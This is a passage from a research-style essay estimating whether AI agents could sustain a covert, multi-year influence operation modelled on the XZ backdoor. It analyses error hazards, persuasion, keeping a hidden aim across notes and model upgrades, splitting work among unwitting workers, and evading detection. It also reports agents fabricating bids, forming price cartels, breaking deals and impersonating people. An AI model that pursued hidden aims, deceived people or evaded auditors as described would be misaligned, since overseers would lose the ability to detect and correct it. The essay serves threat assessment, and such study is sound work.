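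Success on one of Mittal's tasks fell faster than it would at a constant hazard. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to find out where each one led. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-link chains. At a constant hazard, it would have completed 76% of the sixteen-link chains, but it completed only 13%.

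Mittal also reports that the average accuracy of individual steps in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and interprets this as a rising hazard. The drop may not show that, because the average includes steps taken after an earlier error, while a failure hazard is measured only over runs that have not yet failed. Since Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from a first error, accuracy could fall simply because more runs had already gone wrong by the last third.

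The way hazard changes over a task can differ between agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured hazards directly in a test where an agent in a simulated room had to wait about 20 simulated minutes without eating. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was low and almost flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite usually gave in during the first two or three minutes, while Llama 3.1 8B's hazard was high at the start and again near the end.

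The studies also found different effects from shortening a model's history. Sinha and colleagues found that models did better when they could see only their most recent turns, since this hid their old mistakes. In Mittal's tasks, a shorter history made success fall faster with each added step. The results probably differ because continuing a sum requires only the latest total, while other tasks need details from much earlier. A succession of agents working from notes would face the same trade-off, since a short note leaves out old mistakes along with information that may matter later.

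### Fatal and recoverable errors

In the step model, every error ends the attempt, but most errors in ordinary work are recoverable. For example, a programmer whose code fails a test reads the error message and tries again.

Over a long task, an agent's chance of success depends heavily on whether it can recover from failures. Suppose a 2,000-hour operation consists of 50 pieces of 40 hours each, and an agent has a 50% chance of completing a piece at each attempt. If any failure ends the operation, the agent's chance of completing all 50 pieces is about one in 10¹⁵. If it always notices a failure and can repeat the piece without penalty, it is certain to finish eventually and needs about 100 attempts on average, or two per piece.

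In real operations, some failures are fatal and the agent can retry after others. If a fraction *f* of failures is fatal, the agent eventually completes a given piece with probability 1/(1 + *f*), and all 50 pieces with probability 1/(1 + *f*)^50.

| Share of failures that are fatal | Chance of completing all 50 pieces |
|---|---|
| All | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% |
| None | 100% |

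The agent in this table has the same error rate in every row. Its chance of finishing the task depends on what happens after an error, and that chance is 50% if about one error in 70 is fatal.

An agent has to detect an error before it can recover from it. In a follow-up to the ledger experiment, Serval set the model's running count to ten above the true value. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When Serval instead placed the correct count before each new record, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The model could count, but nothing in its own history showed that the number was wrong.

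Looking ahead can also serve as a check on errors. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) compared agents that choose the best-looking next step with agents that first explore where each option leads. The step-by-step agents made short-sighted choices early and rarely recovered from them, while the agents that looked ahead recovered no matter where the first error occurred. *LEAD* (2026) argues that larger models make fewer errors per step, but that this alone does not prevent compounding, and that stable work over a long task requires splitting it up.

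In METR's MirrorCode tests, an agent can recover from almost every error because it can keep comparing its program with the original. A covert operation offers fewer such checks, since an agent can't ask a colleague whether its cover story is convincing.

### Which errors a covert operation contains

In the XZ operation, errors did little harm for most of the 29 months. If Lasse Collin rejected a patch, Jia Tan could correct it and send it again. An awkward email or a bug in a release would have looked like a volunteer's ordinary mistake. People forgive honest mistakes, which helps a covert agent that does honest work. Even a lost opportunity, such as a maintainer choosing someone else, would have ended only the attempt on that project.

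The serious errors came with the hidden code, where two similar faults could each have exposed the operation. Testers reported one, and Tan fixed it before anyone understood it. The other slowed remote logins, and Andres Freund traced the slowdown to the backdoor before Tan had fixed it. Once Freund had told the public, nothing Tan did could undo the exposure. An error in covert work therefore often becomes fatal only when someone else discovers what it means, and until then the agent has time to fix it if it knows about the error.

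This suggests counting only the hours of an operation in which errors are likely to be fatal. The low estimate for building the XZ backdoor and running the false correspondents was 200 hours, out of a total of about 600. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 3% chance of getting through 200 hours under a constant hazard, 16% under the Weibull curve and 22% under METR's, compared with 0.003%, 3% and 10% for all 600 hours. The time in which an error could have been fatal was probably shorter still, because much of those 200 hours went into private work that Tan could redo.

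These chances may still be too high or too low, because METR's horizons include some recovery from errors. An agent in METR's tests can run its code, see what breaks and fix it before submitting an answer, and METR counts only the result. In work with fewer such checks, more errors would survive to the end, and an agent with a measured horizon of 40 hours would have a shorter horizon there. Its horizon could be much longer while it is building trust among people who expect beginners to make mistakes.

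## Whether skill on software tasks carries over to people and institutions

METR measures time horizons mostly on software tasks, but a covert bid for influence depends mostly on people. The XZ operation required both Jia Tan's patches and persuading Lasse Collin to share control of the project. Only the patches resembled METR's tasks, since anyone could run the code and see whether it worked.

METR's tasks are self-contained, so their instructions contain nearly everything an agent needs to know. Trust depends on things nobody writes down, such as who fell out with whom two years ago, and it is harder to check than code. A clumsy first attempt doesn't make a bug harder to fix, but someone who has caught a newcomer in one lie will read the next email with more suspicion. METR similarly notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results that no algorithm can score.

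For a forecast, what matters is how much shorter agents' horizons are in this kind of work, and whether they grow as fast.

### Messier tasks, stricter graders and other kinds of work

METR's original time-horizon paper, from March 2025, listed 16 properties that make a task messy, including mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the agent works, vague criteria for success, and opponents who exploit poor moves. After allowing for human task length, each additional property lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points. Success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness didn't obviously slow agents' progress.

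The tasks averaged about three points for messiness and none scored above eight, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Winning over a wary maintainer probably belongs in that range too, since it has all four properties just mentioned. The penalty of eight percentage points per messy property can't simply be extended that far, because seven more properties would take an agent from a 50% success rate to below zero.

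Stricter grading also lowers the results. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing work that METR reviewed was ready to merge, because it lacked tests or documentation or was badly formatted. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix each piece. That is little extra work for an employer, but it matters more to an agent trying to become a maintainer, because the people it has to impress would have to make the fixes.

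METR also compared horizons across domains in 2025. The best models had horizons of roughly one to several hours on competition mathematics, science questions and programming. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an agent operates a computer through its screen, though they were growing at a similar rate. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold gap between writing code and gaining a committee's confidence would not be surprising, then, but METR's comparisons did not include any task like the latter.

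### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes some of the first tasks meant to test judgement in AI research. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers, who design evaluations for a living, scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

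Models have improved at designing evaluations, though. METR rates some newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is hard to reconcile with the absence of a single useful design, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. We also can't calculate a doubling time from ratings like these. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

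METR (2026) had already used a test of conceptual reasoning in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release. The test came from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Human experts rated each critique on how central its target was, how successfully it attacked that target, whether its claims were correct, how clear it was, and how much of it was irrelevant. Models score well if their ratings, or their rankings of two critiques of the same text, agree with the experts'.

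Scores on this test rose with the models' general capability, which suggests that this kind of judgement improves as models do. But extra reasoning before answering typically didn't help, whereas in the running-total experiment it stopped models from compounding their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning on reasoning probably drove much of the recent growth in software horizons, so skills that gain little from reasoning may have improved less than software skills.

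Results are similar for ordinary office work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch AI concluded that the models could not yet automate its work.

### Tasks handed to agents at OpenAI and Google

Companies can also measure how often agents succeed at the work their staff actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, does this for AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished without human intervention:

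| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that the rise is an imperfect measure of ability because its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. They may have started assigning harder work, which would hide some of the progress, or learned which tasks agents do well, which would exaggerate it.

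Drawing METR's curve through these figures, using the logarithmic midpoint of each band, gives rough time horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, whereas on METR's own tasks the two horizons have followed very similar trends.

The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in success rates because they lie far outside the two bands. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed.

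Success also varied by kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. If the two kinds of task were about equally long, this gap would correspond to a roughly 40-fold difference in horizon on the October curve. The weaker result was in ordinary software engineering, so the distinction between software and other work doesn't explain where agents struggle. Familiarity with a large, changing system may matter as much as the type of work.

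OpenAI announced in its September report *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. An agent that wanted influence over the company would need to affect those decisions, and its success rate on assigned tasks is weak evidence of whether it could.

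Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly concludes that the company's AI research and development has not significantly accelerated end to end, and that some components are being automated while humans remain involved.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the two companies' data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark, and Naam thinks this favours clear-cut problems even within computer science.

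Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the models each company was using, the estimated 80% horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also estimated that the best model available anywhere on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are the fairer test of whether skill carries over, because they compare the same models in two settings.

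In an addendum, Naam considers three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. The 26.7-hour estimate looks too high. If the best agents had a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November, their 80% horizon was probably between four hours (using Opus 4.6's ratio) and seven (using a METR curve with a slope of 0.8). That is 20 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which makes the 33-fold gap plausible but not the 133-fold one.

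Public models give little support to another objection, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies that published data. According to Mantell and Stewart, in October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the Epoch index with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's internal agents could still be better at real work, but Naam complains that the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

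The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. People sometimes ask for things that can't be done, because a file is missing or the idea was wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the tasks there are like this, but if a fifth were, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Excluding them would raise October's 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes and its 50% horizon from 2.2 to 4.1 hours.

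The hours may also not be comparable, because METR's human times come from people new to the task, while an OpenAI researcher's estimate may assume someone who knows the code. In METR's original paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to resolve the same issues. If the same ratio applied here, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between two- and sevenfold. A systematic error in METR's human times, of the kind ErnestScribbler considered, could also shrink or widen the gap.

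Differences in measurement could therefore explain most of the gap, but the correction for familiarity helps only if the target length is measured in the same kind of hours. The XZ estimate counts Tan's own hours, so the uncorrected gap may be more accurate for the later part of a scheme like that. Impossible tasks matter less for a scheme than for an employee because an agent that chooses its own targets can avoid some of them.

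### How a gap changes the crossing date

A constant 33-fold gap takes five doublings to close, or 18 months at the current pace. The table below divides the 40-hour horizon by 33, to about 1.2 hours, and gives the wait from late November 2026 under different assumptions about how fast the horizon grows on real work.

| Target | No gap | Constant gap | Real-work horizon doubles every 5 months | Every 7 months |
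|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 7 months | 26 months | 36 months | 50 months |
| XZ operation, low estimate | 14 months | 32 months | 45 months | 63 months |
| One work-year | 20 months | 38 months | 53 months | 75 months |

If the gap between software tasks and real work stayed constant, agents would reach a horizon of one work-year in real work in early 2030 instead of July 2028. If the horizon in real work doubled every five months, as the OpenAI figures suggest at 50% success, the gap would double about every 13 months and the date would move to spring 2031. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the date would be early 2033.

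Naam thinks the gap is widening fast, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends imply. The success rates from March and October support this for the 80% horizon, but much less for the 50% horizon. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which is another reason to expect some widening. But the gap could also close, because companies now have large records of where their agents fail at real work and a strong commercial reason to train on them.

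Even the later dates are for AI research, where much of the work is code and the people involved want the agent to succeed, whereas covert influence-seeking involves people who would resist if they understood what was happening.

### Persuasion, negotiation and strategy

Language models were good at short persuasive conversations by 2025. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those details, it did about as well as a person. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who could earn a bonus for steering quiz-takers towards particular answers. The model was more successful, whether the answer it promoted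 was right or wrong.

These experiments used paid volunteers. In a less artificial setting, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where members reward comments that change their minds. They reported in a draft that the accounts earned these rewards three to six times as often as human commenters. The comparison was loose because the human commenters chose which discussions to join. The researchers decided not to publish after an outcry over the deception.

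Persuasiveness may not grow at the same rate as task horizons. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or personal details about the listener mattered less. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Inaccuracy does little to hurt a persuader in a ten-minute conversation, but a colleague who works with an agent for two years has time to check its claims.

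Agreeing with a model is also a much smaller concession than sharing authority with it. People in these studies could agree without giving anything up, whereas Collin had to give a stranger power over software that others relied on. No experiment has tested whether an agent can earn that kind of trust from someone with something to lose. On METR's scale, a persuasive conversation is a task of minutes, so success at it shows that agents have one of the skills a long scheme needs, but it doesn't show how long a scheme they could manage.

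Evidence on negotiation comes mostly from agents bargaining with each other. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) analysed more than 180,000 negotiations from a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Warm agents did better overall, as warm people often do, while dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used tricks that would not work on a person, such as inserting text that the other agent might mistake for instructions. Where institutions delegate decisions to agents, such tricks could be more useful than warmth to an influence-seeking agent.

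Agents showed more weaknesses when they had to work with colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues) placed agents in a simulated software firm and gave them 175 tasks, some of which required messages to simulated co-workers. The best agent of early 2025 completed about 30% of the tasks. One agent that could not find the right person in the chat system changed another user's name to that person's, and an employee who did that in a real office would quickly lose people's trust.

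Agents have improved quickly at some kinds of strategy. Slay the Spire is a card game in which each choice affects fights much later. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. But the game has fixed rules, shows the player what most opponents are about to do, and ends in a clear win or loss. Cicero, a system Meta built for the negotiation game Diplomacy, did something closer to dealing with people in an institution. It had to form alliances with people who might betray it, and in 2022 it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league. But it relied on a separate planning program built for Diplomacy, and a general agent inside a company has no such program for office politics.

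Current models could probably have written the messages used in the XZ operation, such as Jigar Kumar's complaints and Tan's patient replies. It was harder to decide which project had a tired maintainer, when pressure would help, and which routine task would matter a year later. METR found that agents in AI companies were significantly worse at strategic judgement than at checkable work, which suggests that these decisions would limit an agent attempting something similar more than writing the messages would.

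## Whether agents hold a course over weeks and months

An agent that could pick a suitable project with a tired maintainer would still have to stick to its plan for years. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls this ability *coherence*, meaning that an agent's actions stay consistent with a single, evolving idea of its goal and how to reach it. The survey distinguishes between the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and whether a system remembers anything between sessions. An agent could complete the longest task in METR's set and remember nothing about it the next day. The best evidence on coherence therefore comes from agents that people leave running, often on fairly easy work.

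### A simulated year of vending machines

Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives an agent a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. The agent must make a great many simple decisions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a run can exceed 20 million tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), far more than current models can take in at once. In the original 2025 version, every model failed in some runs because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop.

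The second version adds failed deliveries, customers who demand refunds and suppliers who try to exploit the agent. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, and Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record in simulated vending with an average balance of $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.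 Opus 5's balance was less than a fifth of the human estimate, but that estimate is for a business without rival agents.

Opus 5's dishonest tricks all served its assigned aim, which is a different kind of failure from forgetting an order. So agents have become better at pursuing one aim through a very long series of actions. The simulation is still an easy test of coherence, because the aim is in the instructions and the simulated clock skips the waiting. Breaking promises also does an agent little harm there. Jia Tan, by contrast, needed Lasse Collin's goodwill for more than two years and could not have cheated him in the first month.

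### Shops and a café

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. It started with a vending machine in Anthropic's office and moved on to whole shops and cafés within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

The office shop lost money at first. The agent running it, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 named Claudius, once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase of several months, in which Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. The most useful changes included better records and fixed procedures, such as requiring Claudius to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic compares these procedures to the institutional memory that keeps employees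 from repeating old mistakes.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two agents sometimes spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A member of staff convinced Claudius, without evidence, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive agent, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee had won the job of chief executive. People still had to stock the shelves and get the agents out of bad deals.

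In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company credit card and a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired the staff, but failed to carry out its one instruction, which was to make a profit. Luna also wrote a staff handbook that called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna kept excusing the lateness because the handbook had dropped out of its memory. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit.

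Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones would also have dismissed the employee. The replay tests what an agent decides once someone has pointed it to the rule, not whether it would have remembered the rule by itself. Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to Stan, but Claude Opus 4.8 according to The Star.

By August the shop's balance had fallen to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate account of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

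The longest of these trials with a known start date is a café in Stockholm, which an agent named Mona has run since mid-April 2026 using Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, got a permit for outdoor seating and advertised for staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a month it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explained that Mona completely forgets past orders once they no longer fit in its context window, the text a model can process at one time. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that seven months in, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days Mona cost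 at least as much to run as the café took in.

These losses are weak evidence about coherence, since many cafés with human managers fail too. It is more informative that Luna and Mona kept running a shop and a café but lost track of their own earlier decisions, such as a rule about lateness or an order for gloves. A covert aim would be more like Luna's handbook than the instruction to make a profit, because no one else would remind the agent of it.

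### AI Village

AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, has run a group of agents every weekday since 1 April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and email account, and they all share a group chat. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* is Kozobarich's account of following the project as an outside observer while it grew from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight. Each goal lasts one to three weeks. The organisers set most of the goals, such as reducing global poverty or opening online stores, and send only a few steering messages a week.

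About every 40 actions, an agent writes down what it wants to remember and starts afresh with only its notes and some recent messages. When the notes get too long, it rewrites them more briefly, and sometimes a fact disappears. According to AI Village, an agent may forget that it has a Twitter account and never post again.

Agents' notes can also include a conclusion without the doubts that went with it. During the poverty project, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. One of them, Heifer International, sent a polite rejection that was probably automated. The agents treated this as evidence that the tool was useful and saved that conclusion in their notes. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

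Open-ended goals caused trouble because the agents couldn't tell when they had finished. A plan for a scavenger hunt grew within five minutes into a worldwide scheme with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a data dashboard. Each addition made sense given the one before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem and once stopped work 80 minutes early after promising to make progress. The organisers eventually added automatic reminders for idle agents.

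Newer models stay on course better. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, which reviews the Village's first nine months, reports that OpenAI's o3 regularly dropped its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, but GPT-5.2 had not. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent days convinced that it was trapped, while Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks.

The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, even though they had become more persistent. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the drop mainly to the loss of an audience. In 2025 people watched the agents, helped them in the chat and made most of the donations, but by 2026 the chat was closed to humans and the novelty had worn off. An agent trying to gain influence would also depend on people's interest.

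### Software projects that ran for weeks

The longest uninterrupted runs are in software. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, in which hundreds of agents worked on a single project and wrote more than a million lines of code. According to a summary by the developer Willison (2026), also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, some agents planned the work, others carried it out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. In early 2026 one such system spent a week building a web browser without human help. Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Cursor's *Self-driving codebases* describes the result as almost entirely runnable, with imperfections that the company had expected.

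Factory, another seller of coding agents, advertises a longer run in the AI Council conference talk *When Your AI Agent Runs for 16 Days Straight* (2026). Its system divides a project into features, gives each one to a worker that starts with a clean context, and checks the result at every milestone.

An agent can run for a long time without finishing its project. On SWE Marathon, a test of project-sized software tasks, the best agent completed only 26%, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. That agent used Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer among the strongest models. The average attempt used 31 million tokens and the longest used 877 million.

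The Cursor and Factory systems can run for weeks because no worker has to remember the whole project. The code and the task list record the purpose, so each worker needs only its own assignment. Running a scheme from notes would use the same approach, which these systems show works when the purpose is public and anyone can test the result. The planner of a covert scheme could give innocent-looking assignments to workers that know nothing about it, but the planner would then have to retain the hidden purpose throughout.

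### How long deployed agents work alone

In ordinary use, agents stop much sooner. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by the blog The Greek Courier), Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before handing control back to the user. The median stretch of work, called a turn, lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, although Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was nearly five hours.

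The turns are measured in running time, though. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of running time corresponds to three and a half hours of human work. At that speed, the longest turns were fairly close to the limit METR measured, but nearly all the others were far below it.

This limit seems to have come as much from users as from the models. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the increase was steady, without jumps at each new model release, so better models alone don't explain it. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. These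 figures are nearly a year old, and the longest turns have probably grown since.

An agent that works in short turns can still pursue a long plan, because it can continue in the next turn. But after every turn a person decides what happens next. An agent with its own plan would have to get back to it from whatever it had just been told to do, perhaps thousands of times.

### Where errors enter a long run

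A run can also be long only because it is going badly. Wang and colleagues distinguish the *required horizon*, the number of steps a task needs, from the *realized horizon*, the number an agent takes. A task that needs twenty steps can take eighty if the agent keeps failing. In one of their examples, from TheAgentCompany's simulated office, an agent that needed information from a colleague sent its question to the wrong person and then spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes outside its own records, both of them mistakes.

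The café's seven months and AI Village's many months of notes are realized lengths in this sense. They show how long an agent ran, but its progress has to be judged by the results. If agents spend trillions of tokens on a browser that only partly works, they haven't necessarily completed a task of that size.

Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents and trace each failure to the earliest error that led to it. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median error came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further 67% of the run. Most of the errors were wrong decisions or invented facts, and they went into a plan or set of beliefs that later steps relied on.

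In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. Restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the plan itself was wrong and the agent would have followed it again.

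The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents make an early mistake and fix it. The runs were also short, with medians of 33 and 9 steps for the two main systems. Nobody has checked Claude's readings by hand on a large scale, though they fell within one step of independent human labels in 59% of the runs that could be compared. Still, the pattern matches the Heifer episode, in which an early misreading went into the notes and nobody questioned it. In a slow scheme, a wrong belief about who controls a project could misdirect months of work before anything visibly failed.

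### Two years compared with the longest runs

The table compares a two-year operation with the longest documented runs. For the businesses, it counts the time up to the latest report.

| Run | Calendar time | Two years is longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's web browser | 1 week | 104 |
| Factory's software run | 16 days | 46 |
| Longest goals in AI Village | 3 weeks | 35 |
| Luna's shop in San Francisco | 5 months | 5 |
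| Project Vend | at least 6 months | at most 4 |
| Mona's café in Stockholm | 7 months | 3.4 |

AI Village has run for well over a year, but its agents get a new goal every few weeks. People set the goal in nearly all these runs. Village agents sometimes choose their own goals, but usually pursue them for only a week.

The gap is mostly in calendar time. The XZ operation lasted two years, but its work would amount to 5 to 25 days of continuous running for a fast agent, and Factory's 16-day run already falls within that range. The agent would spend most of the remaining time waiting.

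An agent doesn't have to keep running while it waits. A program can start it when an email arrives, and Claudius had a tool for setting itself reminders. Agents that run continuously have more trouble waiting. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in AI Village that "the hardest skill for an agent is stopping", and Claudius and its chief executive spent idle nights sending messages. An impatient agent could ruin a slow scheme by writing to a maintainer too often.

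Circumstances also change over two years. A maintainer may leave, or a company may change who approves what, and the agent has to revise its plan while keeping its aim. Agents have sometimes struggled with such revision even when told the facts. In AI Village, they spent a day looking for a document that had never existed, and when the organisers told them so, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. Kozobarich found that an agent later wrote a history of the project that presented this as the moment when the agents learned to trust their collective experience over official statements.

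An agent could also permanently lose or distort its aim when it rewrites its notes. If it rewrote them weekly for two years, it would do so 104 times, and it would have at least an even chance of keeping the aim only if the risk per rewrite were no more than about 0.7%. If it rewrote them every weekday, the limit would be about 0.13%. Nobody has measured this risk for a hidden aim. AI Village avoids the problem for ordinary goals by repeating the current goal in every agent's instructions. A covert agent could copy a sentence stating its aim unchanged into each new version of its notes. That would make losing the aim unlikely, but anyone who read the notes could find it.

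### When a newer model takes over

Most models don't stay in use for two years. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* puts GPT-5's lifetime at four months. At that rate, a two-year operation would pass through six models and five handovers. According to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*, AI Village's organisers kept swapping in newer models, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed for the whole first season.

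Replacing an agent's model doesn't have to interrupt ongoing work. Project Vend went through three models and its results improved, because each new model got the shop's records, tools and instructions. A new model could take over a covert scheme in the same way if it found the plan in the notes and was willing to continue.

Vending-Bench results suggest that this willingness can change from one release to the next. Andon Labs had found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as they tried to maximise profit. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels and was better aligned overall, but did worse at the business. Twelve days later, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. Behaviour in a business game is only indirect evidence about long-term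 schemes, but a plan that Opus 4.7 had started and written down might well have ended when a company upgraded to Opus 4.8. The plan would have had a better chance of surviving if the company had skipped Opus 4.8 and gone straight to Fable 5.

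## Whether an agent could stay undetected

People can find the notes that preserve a hidden aim through several model upgrades. The *detection hazard* is the chance that someone discovers a scheme in the next stretch of calendar time, given that nobody has discovered it so far. The failure hazard is measured over human task length, because an agent makes its errors while it works. The detection hazard is measured over calendar time, because an auditor can open an old log or question an odd permission even in a week when the agent does nothing.

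If the monthly chance of discovery is a constant *q*, a scheme stays hidden for *n* months with probability (1 − q)^n:

| Monthly chance of discovery | Hidden after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 79% |
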